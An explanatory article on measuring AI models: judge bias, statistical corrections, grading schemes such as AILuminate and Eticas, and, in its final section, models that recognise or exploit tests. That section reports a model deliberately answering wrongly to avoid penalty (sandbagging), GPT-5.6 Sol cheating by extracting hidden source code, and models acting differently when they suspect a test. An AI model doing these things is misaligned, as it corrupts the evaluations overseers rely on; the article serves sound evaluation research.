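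Judges may also favour other models from the same developer. The bias towards the two answers from a judge's own family was 1.27 places, but one of those answers was the judge's own, so the study can't separate family bias from self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama and Mistral judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model scored itself nearly 11 points too high on the medical benchmark HealthBench, while Llama models showed no strong preference. Bias was comparatively small on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether the answer followed an instruction. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that better answers can look like favouritism in a simple comparison of scores, which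 is why studies like Ansari's hold the answer fixed.

### Order, length and wording

Judges can favour an answer because of its place in the list. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers separately for each judge and question, and their main result did not change when they corrected for the remaining effect of position. An evaluator who compares two answers at a time can get similar protection by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treating a changed verdict as a tie.

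Length is harder to deal with. In the doctors' questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in simulated consultations the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. Longer answers may be more complete, which the rubric rewarded. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions. An evaluator can pad some answers without adding information and check whether the scores rise.

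Changing the judge's instructions can also reorder answers of similar quality. When Ansari's judges ranked eight answers with and without the rubric, the two rankings agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time and on the top answer 87.1% of the time, but the full order matched in only 16.1% of cases. A claim that one model leads by a wide margin should be less affected by such a change than a claim about which model came fourth.

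### Scale and consistency against shared errors

LLM judges save human graders' time. The eight models in Ansari's study wrote 4,960 answers to the doctors' questions. At five minutes each, a doctor would need more than 400 hours to grade them all once. An LLM judge also applies the same rubric to every answer, and the evaluator can rerun it on old answers when the rubric changes.

Human marks are an imperfect standard for checking automatic graders, because examiners can disagree with one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three LLM judges marked 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Average agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that counts large differences more heavily, was 0.47 among the examiners and 0.71 among the judges. Most of the gap came from three answers on points that the marking rules didn't cover.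 Without those answers, the two groups were about equally consistent.

Those three answers could also support the opposite view. Where the rules give no guidance, three judges may agree because they share a habit, and their agreement doesn't show that the habit is right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with people. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the psychosis study, the majority vote did no better than the best single judge, which had a kappa of 0.75.

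Grading more answers doesn't remove this kind of error. When several people mark 5,000 answers, some of their mistakes cancel out, but an automated judge that always accepts a fee stated without its condition will repeat that mistake throughout. The resulting estimate will be very precise but wrong. To measure the error, the evaluator needs people to mark some of the answers, though far fewer than all of them.

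### Correcting a score for known errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If people mark a sample, the evaluator can estimate both and use them to correct the judge's pass rate. For this correction, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how many people are ill when a medical screening test is imperfect.

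The answers that a judge passes are a mixture of good answers it rightly accepts and bad ones it lets through:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the lender's judge passes 450 of 500 answers, or 90%. A human check has shown that it passes 98% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. The corrected rate is

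(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.68 = 88.2%

The score changes by less than two points, although the judge passes 30% of bad answers. Of the 500 answers, about 441 are good and 59 bad. The judge wrongly fails about 9 of the good ones and wrongly passes about 18 of the bad ones, so the errors partly cancel out in the total, but customers still receive the 18 bad answers. This judge would agree with the human markers on about 95% of all answers, with a kappa of 0.73, and neither figure shows that it misses nearly a third of the failures.

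The same judge would distort a weaker model's score much more. If only half of that model's answers were good, the judge would pass 64%. The difference between the two models would shrink from 38 points to 26, because the judge's errors multiply the true difference by the formula's denominator, here 0.68.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity, which is hard to estimate when bad answers are rare. In a random sample of 200 answers, only about 24 would be bad, so the true specificity could easily be 60% or 80% instead of 70%, which would make the corrected pass rate 86.2% or 89.7%. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human marks between good and bad answers. For this judge, the rule gives roughly 60 bad answers and 140 good ones. Finding 60 bad answers may mean marking many more than 140 good ones. Writing bad answers on purpose could give the wrong specificity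 if they are easier to spot than real mistakes.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes the human marks are correct. When experts disagree, as the Thai examiners did, it corrects the score towards the standard of whoever did the marking.

The judge also has to do better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If it passes bad answers as often as good ones, the denominator is zero and the formula has no solution. If the denominator is close to zero, small errors in the estimates become very large errors in the result. The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. This would happen if the lender's judge passed only 20% of the answers, because a judge that passes 30% of bad answers should pass at least 30% overall. It could happen by chance in a small test, but in a large one it would mean that the assumed error rates are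 wrong.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose the judge also passes 90% of a second model's answers, but catches only 40% of that model's mistakes because they are more convincing. The second model's true pass rate is then 0.30/0.38, or 78.9%. If the lender reused the first model's error rates, it would report 88.2% for both models.

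### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative called prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People mark a random sample of the model's answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and automatic marks to the judge's overall score. If people pass 88 of 100 further answers from the lender's model and the judge passes 91 of the same 100, the difference is −3 points, so the judge's overall score of 90% is corrected to 87%.

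A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the same 87%, while setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores and gives the human figure of 88%. The method chooses λ so that the estimate varies as little as possible, which gives a poor judge little weight. For the lender's judge, λ would be about 0.8.

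With 100 human marks and 500 automatic ones, the typical error would be about 3.2 points using the human marks alone, 3.6 using the Rogan–Gladen formula and 2.4 using PPI++. The formula can therefore be less precise than the human marks alone. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the formula to beat the human marks alone, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

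They still prefer the formula because it can be reused for both weak and strong models, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The simple difference of −3 points can't be reused for other models, since the lender's judge adds 14 points to the score of a model that is right half the time and less than 2 to the score of one that is right 88% of the time. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new human marks for each model.

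### When correction reverses a comparison

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether error rates do stay the same. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark where the correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
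|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw marks | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but Qwen came out ahead on the judge's raw marks, and using the formula with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. The formula's 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have been confident of the wrong winner. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence but widened the interval to more than 100 points. With PPI++, the right model won, but its estimated lead was too large. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also marked Gemma 3 too harshly, so favouritism towards its own family can't explain the result.

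Fiedler recommends checking the formula's denominator, Youden's J, for each model before using any correction. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning. But passing the check doesn't guarantee that the correction will be reliable. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance, yet using the shared formula still produced a winner between two nearly equal models.

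The results cover only two subjects and two small models, and Fiedler doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. But they show that auditors need evidence before reusing one model's error rates for another. An auditor who receives a corrected comparison should ask for the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, the number of human marks used to estimate them, and the uncorrected scores.

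### SimpleAudit: comparing models without human labels

Sometimes there are no human marks to correct with. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models although no suitable safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. Their open-source tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. One plays a user and questions the candidate over several turns, the candidate replies, and a judge marks the conversation from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for the safest outcome. (The paper calls the questioner the "auditor".)

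For N scenarios with marks s₁ to s_N, the score is

100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / (4N)

The tool reports the share of critical failures separately, because the average can hide them. In a test of eight scenarios, seven marks of 4 and one of 0 give the same average score as four marks of 4 and four of 3, which is 87.5 out of 100.

The researchers had no labels to check the scores against, so they tested whether the scores respond to a known difference, depend mainly on the candidate and stabilise over repeated runs. For the known difference, they compared models of three sizes with copies altered to stop refusing harmful requests, running each version ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. With the two larger local judges and questioners, the probability that a random run of the normal model outscored a random run of the altered copy was between 0.89 and 1.00, where 0.5 would be chance. This is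 good evidence that the tool detects a missing safeguard, but weaker evidence that it can tell apart two ordinary models that both refuse most harmful requests.

The choice of candidate explained more of the variation in scores than anything else, with an effect size (partial η²) of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge. Those two effects are large enough that replacing the questioner or judge can noticeably change a score. Gautam and colleagues therefore treat a setup with a different questioner or judge as a new instrument, and compare candidates only when everything else is fixed.

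Their evidence on repeated runs is less convincing. For the normal models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. But those nine runs are also part of the ten, and this overlap alone would reduce the difference from 8.3 points to about 0.9. A new ten-run average is probably uncertain by closer to 3 points.

To choose a judge, the researchers compared local models with GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated critical or high-risk as low-risk or a pass. The two largest did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the same conversations again. However, GPT-5 is only a stand-in for an expert, and the researchers leave comparison with human judgement to future work.

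A stronger questioner didn't always improve the test. When GPT-5 asked the questions, even the safe models did so badly that the differences between them nearly disappeared. That may suit someone looking for weaknesses, but a buyer comparing models needs a questioner that reveals how they differ.

All the local models in the validation were versions of Qwen3.5, so the results can't show whether the judge favours its own family, which also matters for its independence. In a separate experiment with a Qwen judge, Qwen models averaged 68 to 84 on the English scenarios and Gemma models averaged 8 to 24. According to the paper, these scores should not be treated as a safety comparison between the families.

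The researchers also applied their three checks to Petri, an Anthropic tool that looks for unexpected behaviour and scores it on 38 scales. The scale for "concerning" behaviour passed. The scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour failed because it did not separate the normal models from the altered copies at two of the three model sizes. A measure can therefore have stable scores and still fail the checks.

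The Norwegian case study compared Borealis and Gemma 3, neither of which is a Qwen model. It tested each in four sizes, running 36 scenarios ten times. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6, and Borealis had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). At the smallest size, the difference in scores was no larger than the noise. In the language scenarios, Borealis had slightly more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes, so an agency that mainly needs reliable Norwegian might choose differently from one that gives health advice.

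## From single answers to a grade

After the grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail, the evaluator combines the marks into a score. The evaluator then turns the score into a grade by comparing it with a pass mark or converting it into a letter.

### Five ways to combine the same marks

Suppose the invented lender asks two models ten questions, three times each. Eight questions are about fees and two are about privacy. Model A gets five fee questions and both privacy questions right every time, and the other three wrong every time. Model B gets four fee questions right every time and the other four right in two of the three runs. It gets one privacy question right in two runs and always gets the other wrong. Of its five failures on questions it sometimes gets right, three happen in the same run.

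| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 30 answers | 70% | 73% |
| Right at least once in three attempts | 70% | 90% |
| Right in all three attempts | 70% | 40% |
| Worst single run | 70% | 60% |
| Weighted sum: half for fees, half for privacy | 81% | 58% |

Model B wins under the first two rules and Model A under the other three. The average suits a lender that wants to know how many customers will get a good answer. Counting a success if any of several attempts works suits a test for dangerous knowledge, because someone who can keep asking needs only one useful reply. Requiring every attempt to succeed suits work where people must be able to trust any single run.

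Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) applies the strict rule to a test of reading scientific images, in which each model attempts each of 161 tasks three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved 45% in all three runs, while Astra solved 63%. Reporting only the first figure would have made the two models look equal.

An evaluator can't work out the strict or lenient score from the average. If a model has the probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, then

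chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k attempts = pᵏ

The evaluator calculates the lenient and strict scores for each question, then averages each over all the questions. Two models that both average 50% on single attempts can get different scores under these rules. With three attempts per question, a model with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly scores 87.5% under the lenient rule, which requires at least one correct answer, and 12.5% under the strict rule, which requires all three to be correct. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong scores 50% under both rules.

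Estimating p for each question normally takes many runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer, which fits a flexible curve (a mixture of beta distributions) to the spread of success rates across all tasks. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed a reference based on 80. The method can also estimate how much the score depends on prompt wording, by treating each wording as a test item.

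### The standard error and the pass mark

A score from a limited number of questions is partly luck. The standard error measures how far it typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a pass rate p from n independent answers, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The lender's judge passed 450 of 500 answers, or 90%, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 90%, from 87.4% to 92.6%. If the lender repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

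Suppose the lender will approve the model only if at least 85% of its answers are good. The whole interval is above 85%, so the model appears to pass before we correct for the judge's mistakes. The correction lowers the estimate to 88.2%. It also widens the interval because it divides by 0.68.

The judge's error rates are also uncertain, because they come from a human-marked sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty:

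variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judge's pass rate and θ the corrected rate. q₀ is the judge's specificity, estimated from m₀ bad answers, and q₁ its sensitivity, estimated from m₁ good ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance. With 200 good answers and 100 bad ones, the lender gets the last row of this table:

| What the interval allows for | Estimate | 95% interval | Entirely above 85%? |
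|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the 500 answers | 90.0% | 87.4–92.6% | Yes |
| The same, corrected with known error rates | 88.2% | 84.4–92.1% | No |
| The same, with error rates estimated from 300 human marks | 88.2% | 83.4–93.1% | No |

The model's true rate is probably above 85%, but the test was too small to establish this with the usual confidence, so the lower two intervals don't show that the model is bad.

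Marking more answers automatically would raise the lower end of the interval only slowly. With the same 300 human marks, the lender would need about 4,400 test answers to bring it up to 85%, assuming the judge still passed 90% of them. With 600 human marks, about 1,200 test answers would be enough. Lee and colleagues point out that with a very large test, the width of the interval depends only on the human-marked sample.

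The lender also has to decide what counts as passing, preferably before it sees the result. If it requires only an estimate above 85%, a model whose true rate is exactly 85% will pass about half the time. If it requires the whole interval to be above 85%, that model will pass only about one time in 40, but with a test of this size, a model with a true rate of 88.2% will fail about three times out of four.

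An interval can also leave out sources of error without the reader noticing. Fiedler therefore asks evaluators to state which kinds of randomness the interval covers, such as the choice of test questions, the human-marked sample or repeated runs of the judge.

### These questions or all questions of the kind

The standard error formula assumes that the 500 answers are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 100 questions asked five times each, and that the model gets the same 90 questions right every time and the other 10 wrong. The score is still 90%, but the repeats add no information about how the model would do on other questions.

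How uncertain this score is depends on what the lender wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions of that kind that the test could have included.

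In the example, benchmark accuracy is 90% with no visible uncertainty, because the answers never change. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator calculates the average mark for each question and divides the standard deviation of those averages by √100. This gives a standard error of about 3 points and an interval of 84.1% to 95.9%, which no longer clears the pass mark. The lender needs generalized accuracy because real customers ask questions outside the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy would be the right measure if customers could only choose from these 100 questions.

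NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that evaluators often don't specify whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. They usually calculate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Results can therefore be good evidence that one model beat another on a benchmark without being good evidence that it is better at the subject.

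Keller and colleagues tested a further method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 leading language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in several languages). A simple model of this type is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. An AI model with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 3. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the results, so what it learns about a question from one AI model helps it interpret the answers of the others.

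In the tests, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and an auditor should ask whether they did. No statistical method can correct for an unrepresentative test, such as the lender's set with hardly any questions about unusual mortgages.

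The mixed models also provided information that an average leaves out. On GPQA-Diamond, a question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers to each question were more consistent between attempts on the table task than on the fallacy task. A rule that requires success on every attempt would therefore give the two tasks different scores.

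### AILuminate: grades relative to other models

Most readers of a grade never see the uncertainty interval around it. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, gives each chat system one of five named grades in its AILuminate safety benchmark. According to MLCommons, version 1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts per language in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and unqualified advice. A group of specially tuned language models marks each reply as violating the rules or not.

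The grade depends mainly on how a system's violation rate, the share of its replies that are violating, compares with that of a reference. The reference combines the two best-scoring systems that have openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Very Good" means less than half the reference's rate, "Good" means between half and one and a half times that rate, "Fair" means up to three times, and "Poor" means more than three times. Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, a violation rate below 0.1%, which is equivalent to fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 replies.

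Of the 15 systems graded in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, most of them from 2024, none was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was Fair through its API and Good with an added output filter, so a grade applies to the system tested and may not hold for other systems that use the same model.

A relative grade is useful to a buyer who has to choose from the systems on the market, but it is harder to use for a fixed safety requirement. If a system and the reference both violate the rules in 1% of replies, the system is graded Good. If the reference later improves to 0.3%, the system's grade drops to Poor even though its replies haven't changed. MLCommons cautions that a Good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

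Comparing with a reference doesn't fully remove grader error either, because false alarms push all the ratios towards 1, which favours the worst systems. Suppose the reference's true violation rate is 1%, and the grader catches 95% of violations but also flags 1% of acceptable replies. A system with a true rate of 0.4% should be graded Very Good. But its measured rate would be about 1.4%, against 1.9% for the reference, a ratio of 0.71, so it would be graded only Good. A system with a true rate of 3.5% would move up from Poor to Fair.

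The test also covers only single prompts from users with no more than moderate knowledge of how to get around safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that when testers deliberately tried to break the models' safeguards, every model in that test did worse, including several leading models graded Very Good or Good. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for such attacks, but it is still a draft, and its report doesn't identify the systems tested.

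### Eticas: letters from tests, documents and judgement

The auditing company Eticas proposes letter grades that cover more than test results. Its *AI Audit Leaflet* (working draft, May 2026) gives a system a grade from A to E in each of five areas: fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance. Within each area, the auditor scores a series of checks from 0 (no problem) to 5 (most severe).

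The scores come from three kinds of evidence. Some are measurements, such as the share of factually correct answers. Others are countable facts, such as how many required fields in a system's documentation are filled in. The rest are the auditor's judgements, such as whether a plan for handling incidents is adequate.

For a measurement, the auditor compares the result with a threshold and a margin, which is the difference that would matter in practice. If the lender sets the threshold at 85% and the margin at 5 points, a score of 90% clears the threshold by the full margin and gets a severity of 0 or 1. The corrected 88.2% is within the margin and gets 2 or 3. The margin prevents a sudden change in severity at 85%, but it reflects practical importance, not statistical uncertainty, so the lender still needs the interval.

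The auditor then goes down this list and stops at the first rule that applies:

| Rule for the checks in one area | Grade |
|---|---|
| At least one 5, and at least half the checks at 3 or more | E |
| At least one 5, or at least half at 4 or more | D |
| At least one 4, or at least half at 3 or more | C |
| None above 2, and fewer than half at 2 or more | A |
| Anything else | B |

Eticas chose these rules over an average so that good results can't cancel out one severe failure. Four checks with severities of 5, 1, 1 and 1 get a D, while four checks at 2 get a B, though both sets average 2.0. (The draft miscalculates the first average as 1.4.) EDPB (2024), a European Data Protection Board document, describes another labelling system, with grades from A to G, that uses minimum requirements for the same reason.

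When a system's answers vary by chance, the auditor repeats the check and records the worst run. This keeps a lucky run from hiding a recurring problem, but it makes the grade depend on the number of runs. If a serious failure occurs in 10% of runs, an auditor has a 27% chance of seeing it in three runs and an 88% chance in 20. A system may therefore get a worse grade than another because it was tested more times. Eticas wants the audit report to state the number of runs. For a fair comparison, every system needs the same number.

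| | AILuminate | Eticas leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Replies to hazardous prompts | Tests, documents and the auditor's judgements |
| Standard | Mostly relative to two small open models | Thresholds for each measurement |
| Combining rule | Share of violating replies | Most severe check and number of poor checks |
| Status | In use | Working draft |

The AILuminate grade is easier to repeat because software does all the marking. The Eticas leaflet can cover things that prompts can't reveal, such as whether anyone reviews changes to the system before release. But two auditors could apply the same rules to the same system and get different letter grades. If one gave the incident plan a 3 and the other a 4, and there were no other serious problems in that area, this difference alone would change a B to a C. The draft leaves the stricter thresholds for high-stakes uses, such as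 medicine and finance, for later publication.

### What a letter hides

A grade doesn't show how close a system came to the next one. If AILuminate's reference has 120 violations in 12,000 replies, a system with 179 is Good and one with 181 is Fair, though chance alone could easily move either count by 20. Systems with 61 and 179 violations would both be Good, although one has nearly three times as many.

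A grade can also leave out how much testing was done. An accuracy of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 98% on 50 prompts, and about 93.3% to 94.7% on 5,000. Eticas uses the same two test sizes to explain why its leaflets for language models must report the number of prompts. The leaflets must also report whether a benchmark has become so easy that most systems do well on it, in which case a good grade means little.

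Combining grades a second time can hide a severe failure. For older kinds of automated decision system, Eticas grades the training data, the model and its use in production separately. It then averages the three grades, rounding towards the worse grade, and a D or E at any stage caps the overall grade at C. With A for the data, A for the model and E for production, the overall grade is C. Eticas labels an E "systemic failure" and a C "moderate issues", so the overall grade understates the problem in production. Its sample leaflet reduces this risk by printing the three stage grades under the overall one. The rule doesn't affect language models, which Eticas grades only as finished systems.

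The choice of weights is harder to see. In the earlier table, Model B won on the plain average, where the two privacy questions made up 20% of the score, and Model A won when privacy counted for half. The ranking changes when privacy counts for about 24%. If an evaluator reports this tipping point, readers can see which side of it their own priorities fall on.

Rules that count checks also contain unstated weights. Under the Eticas rules, severities of 4, 4 and 1 give a D because at least half the checks are at 4 or more. If the auditor adds two easy checks and the system scores a severity of 0 on both, the grade rises to a C, although the system has not changed. An auditor comparing two leaflets therefore needs the full list of checks in each.

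Some publishers are condensing results further for readers without technical knowledge. MLCommons (2026) plans a risk label that would turn benchmark results into a simple indicator for managers and purchasing staff. The label would be easier to use if MLCommons printed the violation rate, its interval and the date of the reference next to it. Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each of the six evaluations in its Decision Index, so a reader with the six scores can recalculate the ranking with different weights.

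## Models that recognise or exploit the test

A score is only useful if the model did the task and would act the same way outside the test. A model can recognise a test and still do the task normally, or copy an answer without any sign that it knows it is being tested.

Suppose the invented lender sends its assistant 500 questions, all from "Test Customer 1", and leaves the answer key in files the assistant can search. If the assistant can tell these conversations from real ones, it recognises the test. To show this, an evaluator must give it examples of both kinds and find that it tells them apart better than chance. If the assistant also takes more care over fees than it does with real customers, the test has changed its behaviour. To show that, the evaluator must change only the signs of a test, for example by asking the same questions under realistic names, and compare the results. If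 the assistant copies the answer key, it earns marks without doing the task. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the record of its actions with the instructions on what it was allowed to use.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript, the full record of a conversation or task, and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.

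Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the user needs the output or is measuring the model. If three of the five answers point to a test, the transcript scores 0.6. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises these scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

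AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. AUROC measures only how well a model's scores rank the transcripts, so 0.89 doesn't mean that Opus was right about 89% of them.

A question that mentions tests may make a model more suspicious. If it raises every score equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the raw scores become hard to interpret. Three leading models gave transcripts from a selection of benchmarks an average score of more than 0.83, while in a separate experiment with only two questions, six models gave real coding sessions an average of about 0.5. A high score for a benchmark transcript therefore means little without scores for comparable real conversations.

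Li and colleagues also found that the choice of transcripts and questions affects the result. All the judge models tended to rate sessions written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real sessions, when it should have accounted for none, and this can change how models rank. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose questions for each model separately.

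The method shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, and they did not test whether it does.

### Reading the reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes remark that they may be in a test, which evaluators can count. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that the model often understood the precise purpose of such tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during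 the model's training.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 made significantly more remarks about testing than earlier models did. The Mythos 5 card describes that model's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant, and notes that the model does not always put either into words.

A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Apollo found that models without written reasoning mentioned tests in under 1% of runs, but this didn't mean they behaved as if they were unaware. Even a model that writes out its reasoning may omit something that affected its answer.

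This also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose one model recognises 60 of 100 tests and says so in 10, while its successor recognises 60 and says so in 5. Mentions have halved, but recognition hasn't changed. Measures can also disagree about the same model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned testing more than other recent Claude models, while data from Anthropic's Petri tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic apparently believes the Petri result is wrong.

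### Examining internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. They record this activity on test prompts and real prompts, then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that separates the two groups. Li and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which such probes worked on Llama 3.3 70B and on four families of open models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use.

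A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can check by suppressing the activity associated with tests and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but the effects on other tests were limited.

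This suggests that Opus 4.6 may help real users with harmful requests more often than the tests indicate. Another explanation, according to Anthropic, is that the model spots misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real users. The suppression also reduced the model's remarks about testing more than its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may understate the effect. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic again reports only modest effects on behaviour so far.

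Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score. The model may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it believes nothing in the test is real. It may also do badly on purpose (sandbagging). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because too good a result would be penalised.

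### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one set of runs

An evaluator that catches a model cheating still has to decide how to count those runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

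METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
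|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates are so far apart partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person would need:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t)

The time horizon is exp(a/b), the value of t at which p is 50%. If the cheating is mostly on long tasks, counting it as success makes b smaller, so the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a much larger t.

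Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and, without cheating, 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve fitted to its success rates falls to 50% at about 11 hours. If counting the cheating runs as successes raises the 16-hour success rate to two-thirds, the curve falls to 50% at 256 hours, although no task in the test was longer than 16 hours.

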